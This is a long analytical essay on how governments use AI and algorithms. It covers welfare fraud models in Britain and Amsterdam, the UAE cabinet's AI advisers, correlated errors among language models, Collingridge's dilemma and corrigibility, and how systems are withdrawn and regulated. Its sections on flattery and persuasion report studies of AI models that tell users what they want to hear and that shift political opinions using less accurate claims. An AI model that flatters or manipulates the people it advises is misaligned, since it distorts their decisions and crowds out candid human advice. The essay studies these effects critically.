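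The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Officials review the requests that the model rates as high risk and, for comparison, a random sample of low-risk requests, without being told which is which. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. It also reports that the model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, although officials were 42 per cent less likely to refuse the older group's flagged requests. DWP decided to retrain the model.

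However, DWP counts a referral as correct whenever an official refuses the payment, so a wrongful refusal counts as a success for the model. The comparison also doesn't show how much fraud there is in total. DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), told Parliament that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure it, and put it between nothing and £60 million a year. The model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Without a better estimate, nobody can say whether that was most of the fraud or a small part of it.

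A live trial may expose faults that tests on old data missed. Amsterdam revised a model for detecting welfare fraud after tests revealed bias. Some biases, including one against women, remained when the city tried the revised model on real cases, and the city scrapped it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Audits and comparison groups cover only people who reach the agency. FRAC gives the example of a SNAP applicant who can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview. The state records the refusal as correct because the applicant didn't complete the interview. To find such people, someone has to collect data independently, for instance by surveying households that appear to qualify but receive nothing. The Oakland simulation estimated drug use from public health data rather than arrests for the same reason. Surveys cost money,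 and people may not answer honestly, but the agency's decisions don't determine who appears in them.

An accurate count can also measure the wrong thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes the outcome that matters, such as a new crime, from the proxy an agency records, such as a new arrest. People who depend on a service are well placed to notice the difference. Tenants might ask the office to count a correct payment as a failure if it arrives after an eviction. The SNAP rule on unclear notices makes the figures harder to interpret, but it counts something that matters to anyone who wants to appeal. If affected people choose some of the measures, they will disagree among themselves, and the office will have to record things it now ignores. It should still publish the simpler error rates so people can compare years.

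### Is it fair to decide by lot?

A random audit requires fairly little from people, perhaps an interview and some payslips, and it need not delay a payment. Deciding a case at random is much harder to justify. If Ines qualifies for a benefit, she has a right to it, and the office may not refuse her to improve its statistics.

The employment office is in an easier position if it has 500 training places and 800 people who could use them. Some people will miss out anyway, and a lottery is arguably fairer than an untested model. Where places aren't scarce, the office could limit its experiment to training some of the people the model would reject. The public pays for the extra training, but no claimant loses anything.

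Bail is the hardest case. Detaining people at random would be indefensible, and releasing defendants whom judges consider dangerous would put other people at risk. A court could limit the experiment to borderline cases, but it would learn nothing about the defendants it is most certain to detain.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* compares a group without risk scores to the control group of a clinical trial. Patients in a trial can usually refuse, but someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent can hardly say no to the office that pays it. Individual consent would therefore mean little. Parliament could instead approve the experiment in public, limit its length, and require the office to stop early if one group is clearly doing worse.

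Refusing to experiment also harms people. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* points out that a comparison group limits the harm from inaccurate predictions to its members, whereas the alternatives spread that harm over everyone. This helps to justify having such a group, but it is little comfort to the people in it, so the office should draw a new group each time rather than leave the same people without help year after year.

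## How can AI advisers keep disagreement in view?

A benefits office can check its decisions by reviewing a random sample, but this doesn't work for the advice a cabinet receives. A cabinet makes few large decisions, those decisions seldom have an agreed right answer, and outsiders rarely learn what the advisers recommended. The main protection against a bad policy is someone arguing against it, before or after the decision. An AI adviser could supply those arguments in minutes, but it could also make them seem unnecessary.

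### The UAE Cabinet's 32 advisers

On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet launched a system of 32 specialised AI advisers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, make recommendations, and follow up on decisions around the clock, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The Cabinet also approved a second system at the same meeting, supported by AI agents and the advisers, for issuing its decisions quickly. The prime minister had already announced, after a trial with the Cabinet, that federal bodies would get AI advisers from January 2026, Middle East AI News reported.

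Ministers still make the decisions, at least formally. In 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), the AI expert Sami Abdelnour said people remain responsible for checking the inputs, weighing political and ethical considerations, and answering for the final decision.

The government has published little that would let outsiders check the advice. In its launch statement, it promised confidentiality and cybersecurity and said that recommendations come from "an approved set of inputs and sources", but it did not name those sources, the people who approve them or the AI models. The statement also did not mention a record of rejected options, a procedure for dissent or an outside reviewer. Sultan Al Raisi, one of several Emirati specialists quoted by Al Bayan, wanted clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability as AI's role in policymaking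 grows.

The list of sources deserves more attention than the confidentiality, since many cabinets keep their papers secret. If the list leaves out residents' complaints, for example, all 32 advisers will overlook the same problems.

### AI advice in Colombian courts

In democracies, officials have sometimes begun using AI advice without a cabinet decision. The US judge who asks AI what words mean chose to do so himself. In Colombia, the body that runs the courts surveyed 3,152 judicial employees and found that roughly one in three had used AI, most often ChatGPT. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of use as largely unsupervised.

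Manrique and colleagues also tested 15 models on Colombian law. The best one answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on questions that needed a written answer. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones, and some did not exist. Relevance and correctness were negatively correlated, so a court clerk could not recognise a good answer by how well it seemed to fit the question. The models had no internet access, and the researchers expect better results from tools that can look up the law.

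### How advice makes a mistake last

Suppose a minister wants to spend less on housing benefit and asks an AI adviser for options. The adviser suggests capping the rent used to calculate the benefit at 700, 750 or 800, and the minister picks 750. Because the list included only caps, nobody has considered building more flats or whether it is acceptable to price hospital cleaners out of the city.

Models may be especially likely to leave out what people have not yet said. Wihbey points out that AI learns from the past, whereas democratic life often depends on tacit knowledge and on preferences people have not yet revealed. For example, cleaners who have not yet had to leave the city centre have written nothing about leaving that a model could learn from.

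Advice can also hide a political choice inside a calculation. If the limit saves 40 million a year and forces 2,000 households to move, then

net benefit = 40 million − 2,000 × cost of a forced move

The limit brings a net gain of 10 million if the adviser puts the cost of a forced move at 15,000, and a net loss of 10 million if it uses 25,000. The recommendation changes at 20,000, and voters could reasonably disagree about whether the cost should be set above or below that figure. A minister who sees only "net benefit: 10 million" may mistake a disputed judgment for a technical finding.

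Years later, when the public turns against the limit, critics will want to know what else the government considered. In Australia and the Netherlands, a lawyer or an adviser had written down warnings, so inquiries could show that officials had received them. If an AI adviser discards an option while drafting and nobody keeps the draft, there will be no record of that option, and a new government will have to begin the analysis again.

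### Does flattery change decisions?

Developers train AI models partly on what users like, and the models tend to agree with whoever is asking. Researchers call this sycophancy. A minister who leans towards a bad policy could become more convinced of it after consulting one of these models.

The broadest experiment so far, reported in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), found the opposite. In it, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting share prices and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or used no AI. The ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, it reduced the gap between people who leaned in opposite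 directions by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no AI, and it made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the gap to grow.

This is probably because the AI still mentioned things people had overlooked, even while agreeing with them. But the more sycophantic version brought people together less, and the choices people made with it did not differ reliably from those made without AI.

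Flattery looks worse when the alternative is a candid adviser. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, people discussed a conflict in their own lives with an AI. Those with a sycophantic AI rated their own behaviour as 1.04 points more justified than those with an AI that didn't flatter, and their willingness to repair the conflict was 0.49 points lower. A flattering adviser can still be better than none, but ministers already have officials to consult, so the comparison with a candid adviser is probably closer to their situation.

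They might also start to avoid those officials. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, who normally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from AI. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of a sycophantic AI than among users of a neutral one, apparently because they felt understood by the AI. The effect is small, and personal advice is not policy advice, but a civil servant who keeps raising objections has a similar disadvantage compared with an AI that agrees.

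### How far can an AI move opinions?

An adviser can also lead people away from their own view. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain. Each person in the treatment groups talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them to adopt a given position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, leading models shifted opinions by about 9 to 12 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour too.

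Adapting the argument to the individual added less than one point on average. Instructions mattered more, since models told only to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points and models told to provide plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

These models were instructed to persuade, so a model instructed to inform would probably shift opinions less. Ministers may also know their subject better than the average participant, but they would use an adviser for months rather than minutes. The experiments show most clearly that whoever writes an adviser's instructions gains influence over everyone who consults it, without changing the model.

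### Three advisers or one?

Asking several models seems an easy remedy. If three reviewers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. Three copies that always err together are wrong 10 per cent of the time, just like one. Suppose instead that half of each reviewer's errors are common to all three. All of them then fail together in 5 per cent of cases, and chance produces a wrong majority in another 0.8 per cent:

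| How the three reviewers err | Share of cases in which the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% |
| Half of their errors in common | 5.8% |
| Always together | 10% |

Models from different companies make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent that random guessing would produce. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

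Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such overlaps into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct. If k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, then

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

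With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 9 ÷ 4.128, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of equal ability would almost never have been wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the wording of the instructions did not remove the shared errors.

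A minister who hears the same answer from three models therefore has little more evidence than one model would provide, just as Condorcet's voters add little evidence if they all read the same newspaper. In another of Kohli's tests, the majority vote was right 77.7 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 84.2 per cent of the time. Disagreement between the models is more useful than agreement because it shows where to look for a mistake.

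### Machine advisers for parliaments

The philosopher Petr Špecián makes the most developed case for AI advisers in a democracy. In *Machine Advisors* (2024), he imagines an assembly of several hundred representatives that has to write a complicated new regulation. Members would consult language models instead of human experts to inform themselves, but only the members would debate and vote.

Špecián expects two main benefits. Expertise would be easier to obtain, since every member could question a model at any hour, whereas human experts are scarce and an assembly must book them in advance. It would also be easier to use, because members could ask for a plainer explanation, steer the conversation towards their own concerns, and combine knowledge from several fields. Most members now rely on shared reports and hearings, or on lobbyists. With a private adviser, each could form an independent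 view before the debate.

He worries more about value imposition than about invented facts. In value imposition, a company's choices about how its model should behave quietly shape what an assembly wants. He suggests that the assembly could require models trained for the task under rules it has approved, and teach members to ask good questions. It could also compare answers from several models, let models debate each other, and have them write dissenting opinions.

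His argument depends on debate catching most systematic faults, and on the remaining errors being random and affecting members one at a time, so that they cancel out in the vote. But if 300 members consult the same model, its mistake may reach all of them, and perhaps nobody in the debate will recognise it. He also expects different models to disagree when their information is unreliable, so that comparing them would expose the problem. Measurements published since then show that models often give the same wrong answer. Although each member would consult a model privately, their views could be less independent than when different experts and lobbyists advised different parties.

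### Are human advisers any better?

Špecián replies that human experts have the same faults. They misremember, exaggerate their certainty, defend their own discipline and please the people who pay them. A model at least has no career to protect, although it has biases from its training.

Researchers have tested parts of this comparison. Manrique and colleagues cite a blind study in which 16 US law professors preferred short answers by AI models to those by their peers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by three older models with those by users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, on 568 questions. The human crowd was far more accurate. Spiro notes that AI systems improved steadily in Metaculus's 2024 and 2025 tournaments but still trailed the best human forecasters at the time.

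People still seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. The errors of Spiro's three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. By Kohli's formula, three advisers with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1. The gap may be smaller, because the human figure comes from a different study and a surprising event makes everyone wrong at once. But Kohli also found that human annotators were more independent than models, with their votes equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

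All these tests measure answers to set questions, but answering such questions is only part of an adviser's work. Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice, not with a human adviser. Špecián himself called for experiments that test human experts against models in simulated assemblies. Until someone runs them on realistic policy decisions, the claim that machines would advise politicians better remains a reasonable guess. Human advisers can also help correct a decision after it is made, by resigning in protest, talking to a journalist or testifying to an inquiry.

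### Building in an opposition

Rival models help most if they have different evidence, because a different brand alone changes little. One adviser could work from the ministry's budget figures and another from tenants' complaints and tribunal rulings. A cabinet office could first test candidate models on past questions and choose those that get different questions wrong. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recommends recording each reviewer's assessment before it sees the others', along with which model produced it. He is writing about AI agents that do scientific research, but the same precautions suit a cabinet. They take little effort and prevent one adviser's early mistake from spreading to the rest.

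Every major recommendation could also come with a minority opinion. Models can argue for whichever side they are assigned, so a ministry can have a competent case against its plan within minutes. For the rent limit, a useful dissent would state that the plan makes sense only if a forced move costs a family less than 20,000, and would propose an option missing from the original list. But dissent could become a ritual, with weak objections that the minister learns to skip. To prevent this, a body outside the ministry could write the instructions for the dissenting model, and the minister could be required to answer the dissent's main point in writing. Someone would also have to check the dissent's facts, given what Hackenburg and colleagues found about persuasive models.

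Opposition parties should be able to question the same AI adviser as ministers, with the same sources and computing power. They have a motive to ask what the minister did not, such as who would have to move and what the result would be under other assumptions. They need not see the minister's conversations with the adviser, so cabinet secrecy could survive. Government and opposition may then share the model's blind spots, which is a reason to give the opposition money for a rival adviser as well. It is unclear who would use this safeguard in the UAE, which has no political parties.

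Governments could publish an adviser's standing instructions, approved sources and model version without revealing cabinet discussions. People could then challenge, for example, an instruction to favour savings. Publishing full logs is more delicate, because ministers who expect to read their questions in a newspaper next week may stop asking frank ones, or turn to a private chatbot that keeps no official record. A reasonable compromise would be to give auditors immediate access and release the logs to the public after some years, as many countries do with cabinet papers. The logs should include the options that the adviser or the minister rejected, with the reasons.

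It would also help if ministers briefly wrote down their initial view before seeing the advice, so that later investigators could measure how far the adviser had moved the decision. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment that allows the same comparison. People acting as city managers make a forecast, receive advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, and then submit a final forecast.

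Advisers could earn trust by making forecasts that someone scores. Suppose that the main adviser puts the chance of a serious shortage of hospital cleaners within two years at 20 per cent, and the dissenting one puts it at 60 per cent. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and lower scores are better. If the shortage occurs, the scores are

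main adviser: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

dissenting adviser: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

One accurate forecast could be luck, but after a hundred forecasts a ministry would know which adviser to consult about staffing. Nobody can score a forecast about a policy the government rejected, so an adviser that talks ministers out of good ideas may keep an excellent record. Even a perfect forecast of how many cleaners will leave does not settle whether the city should let them go.

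## What makes a government AI system hard to withdraw?

A government can accept a sound objection to an AI system and still keep the system because nobody can do the work without it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in 1980. People can easily change a new technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". In his example, designers in 1908 could have changed almost anything about the car, but nobody could foresee how it would pollute the air. Decades later the harm was obvious, but societies had come to depend on driving. Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment.

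The dilemma is less of an obstacle than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well since the 1970s. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, emits gases that chemists already understand. Some of the harms of government AI are familiar too. After Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal, a ministry should know what happens when claimants have to disprove a computer's accusation. But the article finds control harder where a technology's capabilities are broad and loosely defined, or where the risk depends on how people respond to it. Government AI can present both difficulties, because any office can use a language model for any task and a clerk may gradually stop checking its output.

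### Decisions that are easy to correct

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that Collingridge's dilemma gets more attention than his answer to it. Like Popper, Collingridge thought that people cannot avoid mistakes. He therefore put little faith in better forecasts and advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can soon undo. AI researchers now use the same word for an AI system that accepts correction or shutdown.

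To make AI systems easier to withdraw, a government might let different regions use different benefit systems. A country that depends on many small systems can replace one of them without much trouble.

Collingridge also preferred technologies that tolerate error. When an AI that sorts the housing office's post sends a letter to the wrong desk, the letter arrives a day late, but Ines may lose her flat before anyone notices that an AI has wrongly stopped her payments.

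He also considered "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. When nobody can estimate this cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because there is less to write off if it fails. On this advice, a ministry would try a system in one office before paying for a national platform.

He was wary of scale for the same reason. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, giant irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Large systems are cheaper to run as long as the decision to build them was right. The UAE's plan to run all its federal AI agents on one platform could bring similar savings, but it could also be hard to reverse if the decision proves wrong.

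Collingridge noticed that forecasts can entrench a technology too. Energy planners built extra power stations in case demand grew, consumers used more power because it was plentiful, and the planners seemed to have been right. A benefits agency could similarly close its counters because it expects more people to apply online, and more people would then do so because they could no longer apply in person.

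Making a decision easy to correct costs money. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) objects that people who cannot predict a technology's harms cannot know how much to spend on this. The mistakes may be rare or trivial, and when a problem is urgent, it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility. Croy would settle for some easily corrected options among those under development. His objection is weaker for benefit systems, because governments now have a fair idea of how these fail and what the failures cost.

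Genus and Stirling report that other critics accused Collingridge of separating technology too neatly from society, though he replied that the story of a technology obviously includes institutions. They see a tension between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which may need large, rapid ones. They also fault him for not explaining who counts as affected by a technology, or how people with little power could influence decisions about it. That gap matters for government AI because a ministry may be able to withdraw a system quickly while its tenants have no way to make it do so.

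### How dependence builds up

Suppose the ministry discovers the fault in its savings rule three years after introducing the housing benefit system. It could have gone back to the old procedure in the first month, but several changes since then may have made that harder.

A government AI system can be hard to withdraw because the staff who used to do the work have left. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, dismissed its hotline staff shortly before activists showed that its chatbot was giving harmful advice. The charity withdrew the chatbot, but the people who used to take the calls had gone. Clerks who stay may lose their skills, as the Polish doctors seem to have done within months of getting AI help.

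An agency adapts its records and software to its supplier's system over time. According to Tran, an agency that leaves a cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets, redo the adjustments it made to a model, and retrain its staff. This can be expensive. Michigan signed a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

A government AI system is harder to withdraw once other agencies rely on its output. South Africa's relief grant, for example, depends on other public bodies' databases. A body that wanted to replace its database would also have to consider the effect on the grant agency.

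A government AI system is hard to withdraw when the budget already includes its expected savings. Robodebt was a budget measure, so stopping it meant finding the money somewhere else. Laws may also come to be written on the assumption that the system is in place. South Africa's 2022 regulations made online applications compulsory, so a local office could not simply go back to paper when people could not use the website.

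Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Imagine that the ministry receives 10,000 claims a month and that a clerk can decide 100. It once had 100 clerks and now has 20. If it switches the system off, and new clerks take six months to recruit and train, then

backlog = 6 × (10,000 − 20 × 100) = 48,000 claims

Even if the ministry went back to 100 clerks, it could only keep up with new claims, and the 48,000 households would still be waiting. With 120 clerks, it would need two years to clear the backlog. A minister who knows this might reasonably decide that keeping a system with a known fault would do less harm than withdrawing it. If the ministry had kept 60 clerks, the backlog would be 24,000 households.

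### What it takes to end a system

Governments do abandon AI and other automated systems. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 examples of paused or cancelled systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand:

| Stage at which the government stopped | Number |
|---|---|
| Development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After the system was in use | 31 |
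| Ban or moratorium in advance | 18 |

Of 61 cancelled government systems, 31 were already in use. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of those 31 cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge played a part in 18. Across all 61, the most common reason for cancellation was doubt inside government about whether the system worked. The count includes only cancelled systems, so it doesn't show how many faulty ones are still in use.

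Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against particular algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded. When courts or other authorities had to force the owner to stop using an algorithm, the process generally took years. Disabled people in Arkansas needed three years to end the use of an algorithm that had cut their hours of home care. Lawyers in a similar case in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time. Oregon dropped a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. The state had piloted the tool for four years, which is long enough for an office to reorganise its work around it.

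Switching a system off also leaves its old decisions in place unless someone reopens them, and most of the owners in the study never did. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, but nothing to hundreds of others with similar losses.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped a system before it became entrenched. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been using their own judgement to select them. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more real errors. It expected to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

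The team took unusual care. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and earlier benefits but not gender, nationality or age. It chose a type of model whose scores people can explain. The city promised in Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* that staff would check each flagged application before anyone investigated it, and that a different official would make the final decision.

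The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 it told the city to stop, arguing that the intrusion was out of proportion because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some variables, including age, and carried on.

In the first test, the model was 30 per cent more likely to flag people wrongly if they were not Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely if they had a non-Western nationality, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The team changed the weight given to each past case in training, and most of the gap disappeared.

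In 2023 the city tried the revised model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer. Lighthouse Reports suspects this was because the city had set the bar for flagging too low, which would have been easy to fix, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

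The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It describes the bias analysis as inconclusive and says the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. It is unclear how the city could have known this, because reports of the pilot conflict. Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection, leaving nothing to compare it with.

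The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city had made preventing unintended discrimination a condition and could not be certain of meeting it. The city council later agreed. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The city could stop easily because it had not come to depend on the model. It still had its caseworkers, it had built the model itself and had no supplier to pay off, and it had not spent the expected savings. Groot Wassink also had a political reason to stop, since he expected other parties to attack him, rightly, if he continued with a biased algorithm.

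However, the decision left bias in place. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though it had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

### Planning the way out

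Amsterdam also set a condition that no system could meet. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can really establish discrimination only after it has happened. A better stopping rule would compare the model with the caseworkers. For example, the city could have announced that it would stop unless the model led to fewer investigations and its errors were spread across groups at least as evenly as the caseworkers' errors.

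The rule should also state how many cases the pilot needs. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, and that the model wrongly flags 45 men and 55 women. That is a gap of 22 per cent, as in Amsterdam. But a model that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least this large by chance in more than one pilot in three. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the city would need about 780 wrong flags. To avoid putting innocent people through an investigation, it could have experts re-examine flagged applications without any consequences for the applicants, as Amsterdam did in its first test.

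An expiry date puts the burden on those who want to keep a system that is in regular use, because the system ends unless someone decides to renew it. Expiry clauses in other fields have a mixed record. The US Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to lapse after four years, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. In Texas, most state agencies are abolished every 12 years or so unless the legislature renews them, and a permanent commission with its own staff reviews each one first. The legislature has abolished dozens of agencies since 1977 and changed many others. Surveillance powers have stronger defenders than most agencies do, so the comparison isn't a fair test, but it suggests that an expiry date achieves more when someone has the job of preparing the review. Reviewers of an AI system would need fresh error rates and a working alternative, because without an alternative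 they could only vote to renew.

Keeping an alternative means keeping people who can do the work. If clerks decide a random tenth of the housing claims by hand, they stay in practice, and their decisions provide a standard for judging the system. That would take ten clerks in the example above, but ten would be far too few to cope with a shutdown, so the ministry would also need to train people in other teams to step in.

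The agency should then rehearse working without the system. Hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail, and a benefits office could turn its system off for a day. The exercise would show how many claims staff can handle without it, and whether another agency's software breaks when the usual file doesn't arrive. Tran treats a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as good evidence that an organisation could really stop using a system. A right to end the contract, or a list of other suppliers, is weaker evidence.

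The contract still matters, and it should entitle the ministry to its data in a form that other software can read, to the logs, and to continued service while it switches to another system. Few companies will hand over a leading model, but the ministry can insist on owning the instructions, test cases and training examples it would need to adapt a different model.

Good records make it possible to undo past decisions. When students protested against grades assigned by an algorithm, British exam boards could replace everyone's grades with teachers' assessments because teachers had already assessed every student. A benefits agency with no second assessment on file needs stored evidence and model versions to undo its decisions, just as it does to handle appeals. Even Amsterdam, which documented its work well, could not fully reproduce its own results when Lighthouse Reports asked it to.

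All this costs money every year, and a minister looking for savings will ask why it is needed. As Croy's objection implies, the answer should depend on the system. A rehearsed shutdown is necessary for a program that can stop a family's income, but hardly for one that sorts post.

### Who can order the change?

A ministry may have clerks, data and a plan for withdrawing an AI system, but nobody who is obliged to use them. Tran defines authoritative corrigibility as an institution's capacity to connect a well-supported objection to a decision that can change what the institution does. This requires a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible body, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the practical power to carry out the decision.

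Tran imagines two hospitals. In the first, a committee can order an AI system suspended, but the hospital cannot treat patients safely without it. In the second, switching to a different system would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider a proven objection. The first hospital needs a fallback. More spare capacity would not help the second, which needs someone with the authority and the duty to respond.

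In Australia, the objection to Robodebt reached a tribunal that could cancel individual debts but could not stop the income averaging used to calculate them. An ethics panel is similarly limited if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. But an authority that hears an objection and keeps the system can still meet Tran's standard if it gives reasons and remains able to change its mind.

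Amsterdam met the standard only in part. The Participation Council's objection reached officials who could alter the model, and they removed variables in response. But the council's main complaint was that the city should not profile applicants in this way at all, and only politicians could settle that. The elected city council learned of the pilot shortly before it began, and one member felt that the city was informing the councillors rather than asking them. In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the project, recommended ending it, and Groot Wassink ended it later that month. De Zwart's advice may have persuaded him, or the pilot's results may have been enough. Tran warns that cancelling a system doesn't prove an institution has learned anything, because a budget cut can also end one. Tran wants researchers to trace particular objections through to the decision.

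Tran derived these conditions from a review of other scholars' work and has not tested them, so it is unclear whether an institution needs all of them. The conditions also don't address whether the person with the power to act should have that power, since an autocrat, for example, could respond promptly to objections that suited him.

Amsterdam has since abolished the Participation Council. In February 2024 the city withdrew the regulation behind it, saying the arrangement was not working properly, and said it would prepare a new regulation (Gemeente Amsterdam (2024)). In the meantime, it would consult organisations that represent claimants, with no regulation governing how it did so.

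## What does the law now require of government AI?

Amsterdam withdrew a city regulation to abolish the council that had objected to Smart Check. An agency can't so easily remove a right that rests on national or European law. But lawmakers have written separate rules on data, products and procedure, so someone like Ines has to piece together a remedy from them.

### What is in force

The EU's main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A government can make exceptions by law if the law includes suitable safeguards.

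The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. These duties were to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for benefits, policing, migration and the courts, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and they published their first standard for high-risk systems in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

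Older systems have more time to comply. If the housing ministry launches its system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it has until 2 August 2030, so Ines could wait almost three years for protections that tenants under a newer system would have immediately.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Canada's directive on automated decision-making binds federal departments. In the United States, the White House budget office issued a memorandum in April 2025 on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

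The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted a convention on AI. It would oblige governments to give people enough information to contest decisions made with AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada and the United States, but only the EU has ratified it. According to the Council of Europe, the convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including three of the organisation's own members, have ratified it.

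| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force; reform under negotiation |
| AI Act, original list of banned practices | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk public uses | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| UK rules on automated decisions | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Canadian directive | In force for federal departments |
| US memorandum | Agencies' deadline passed in April 2026 |
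| Council of Europe convention | Not in force |

### Knowing that a system was used

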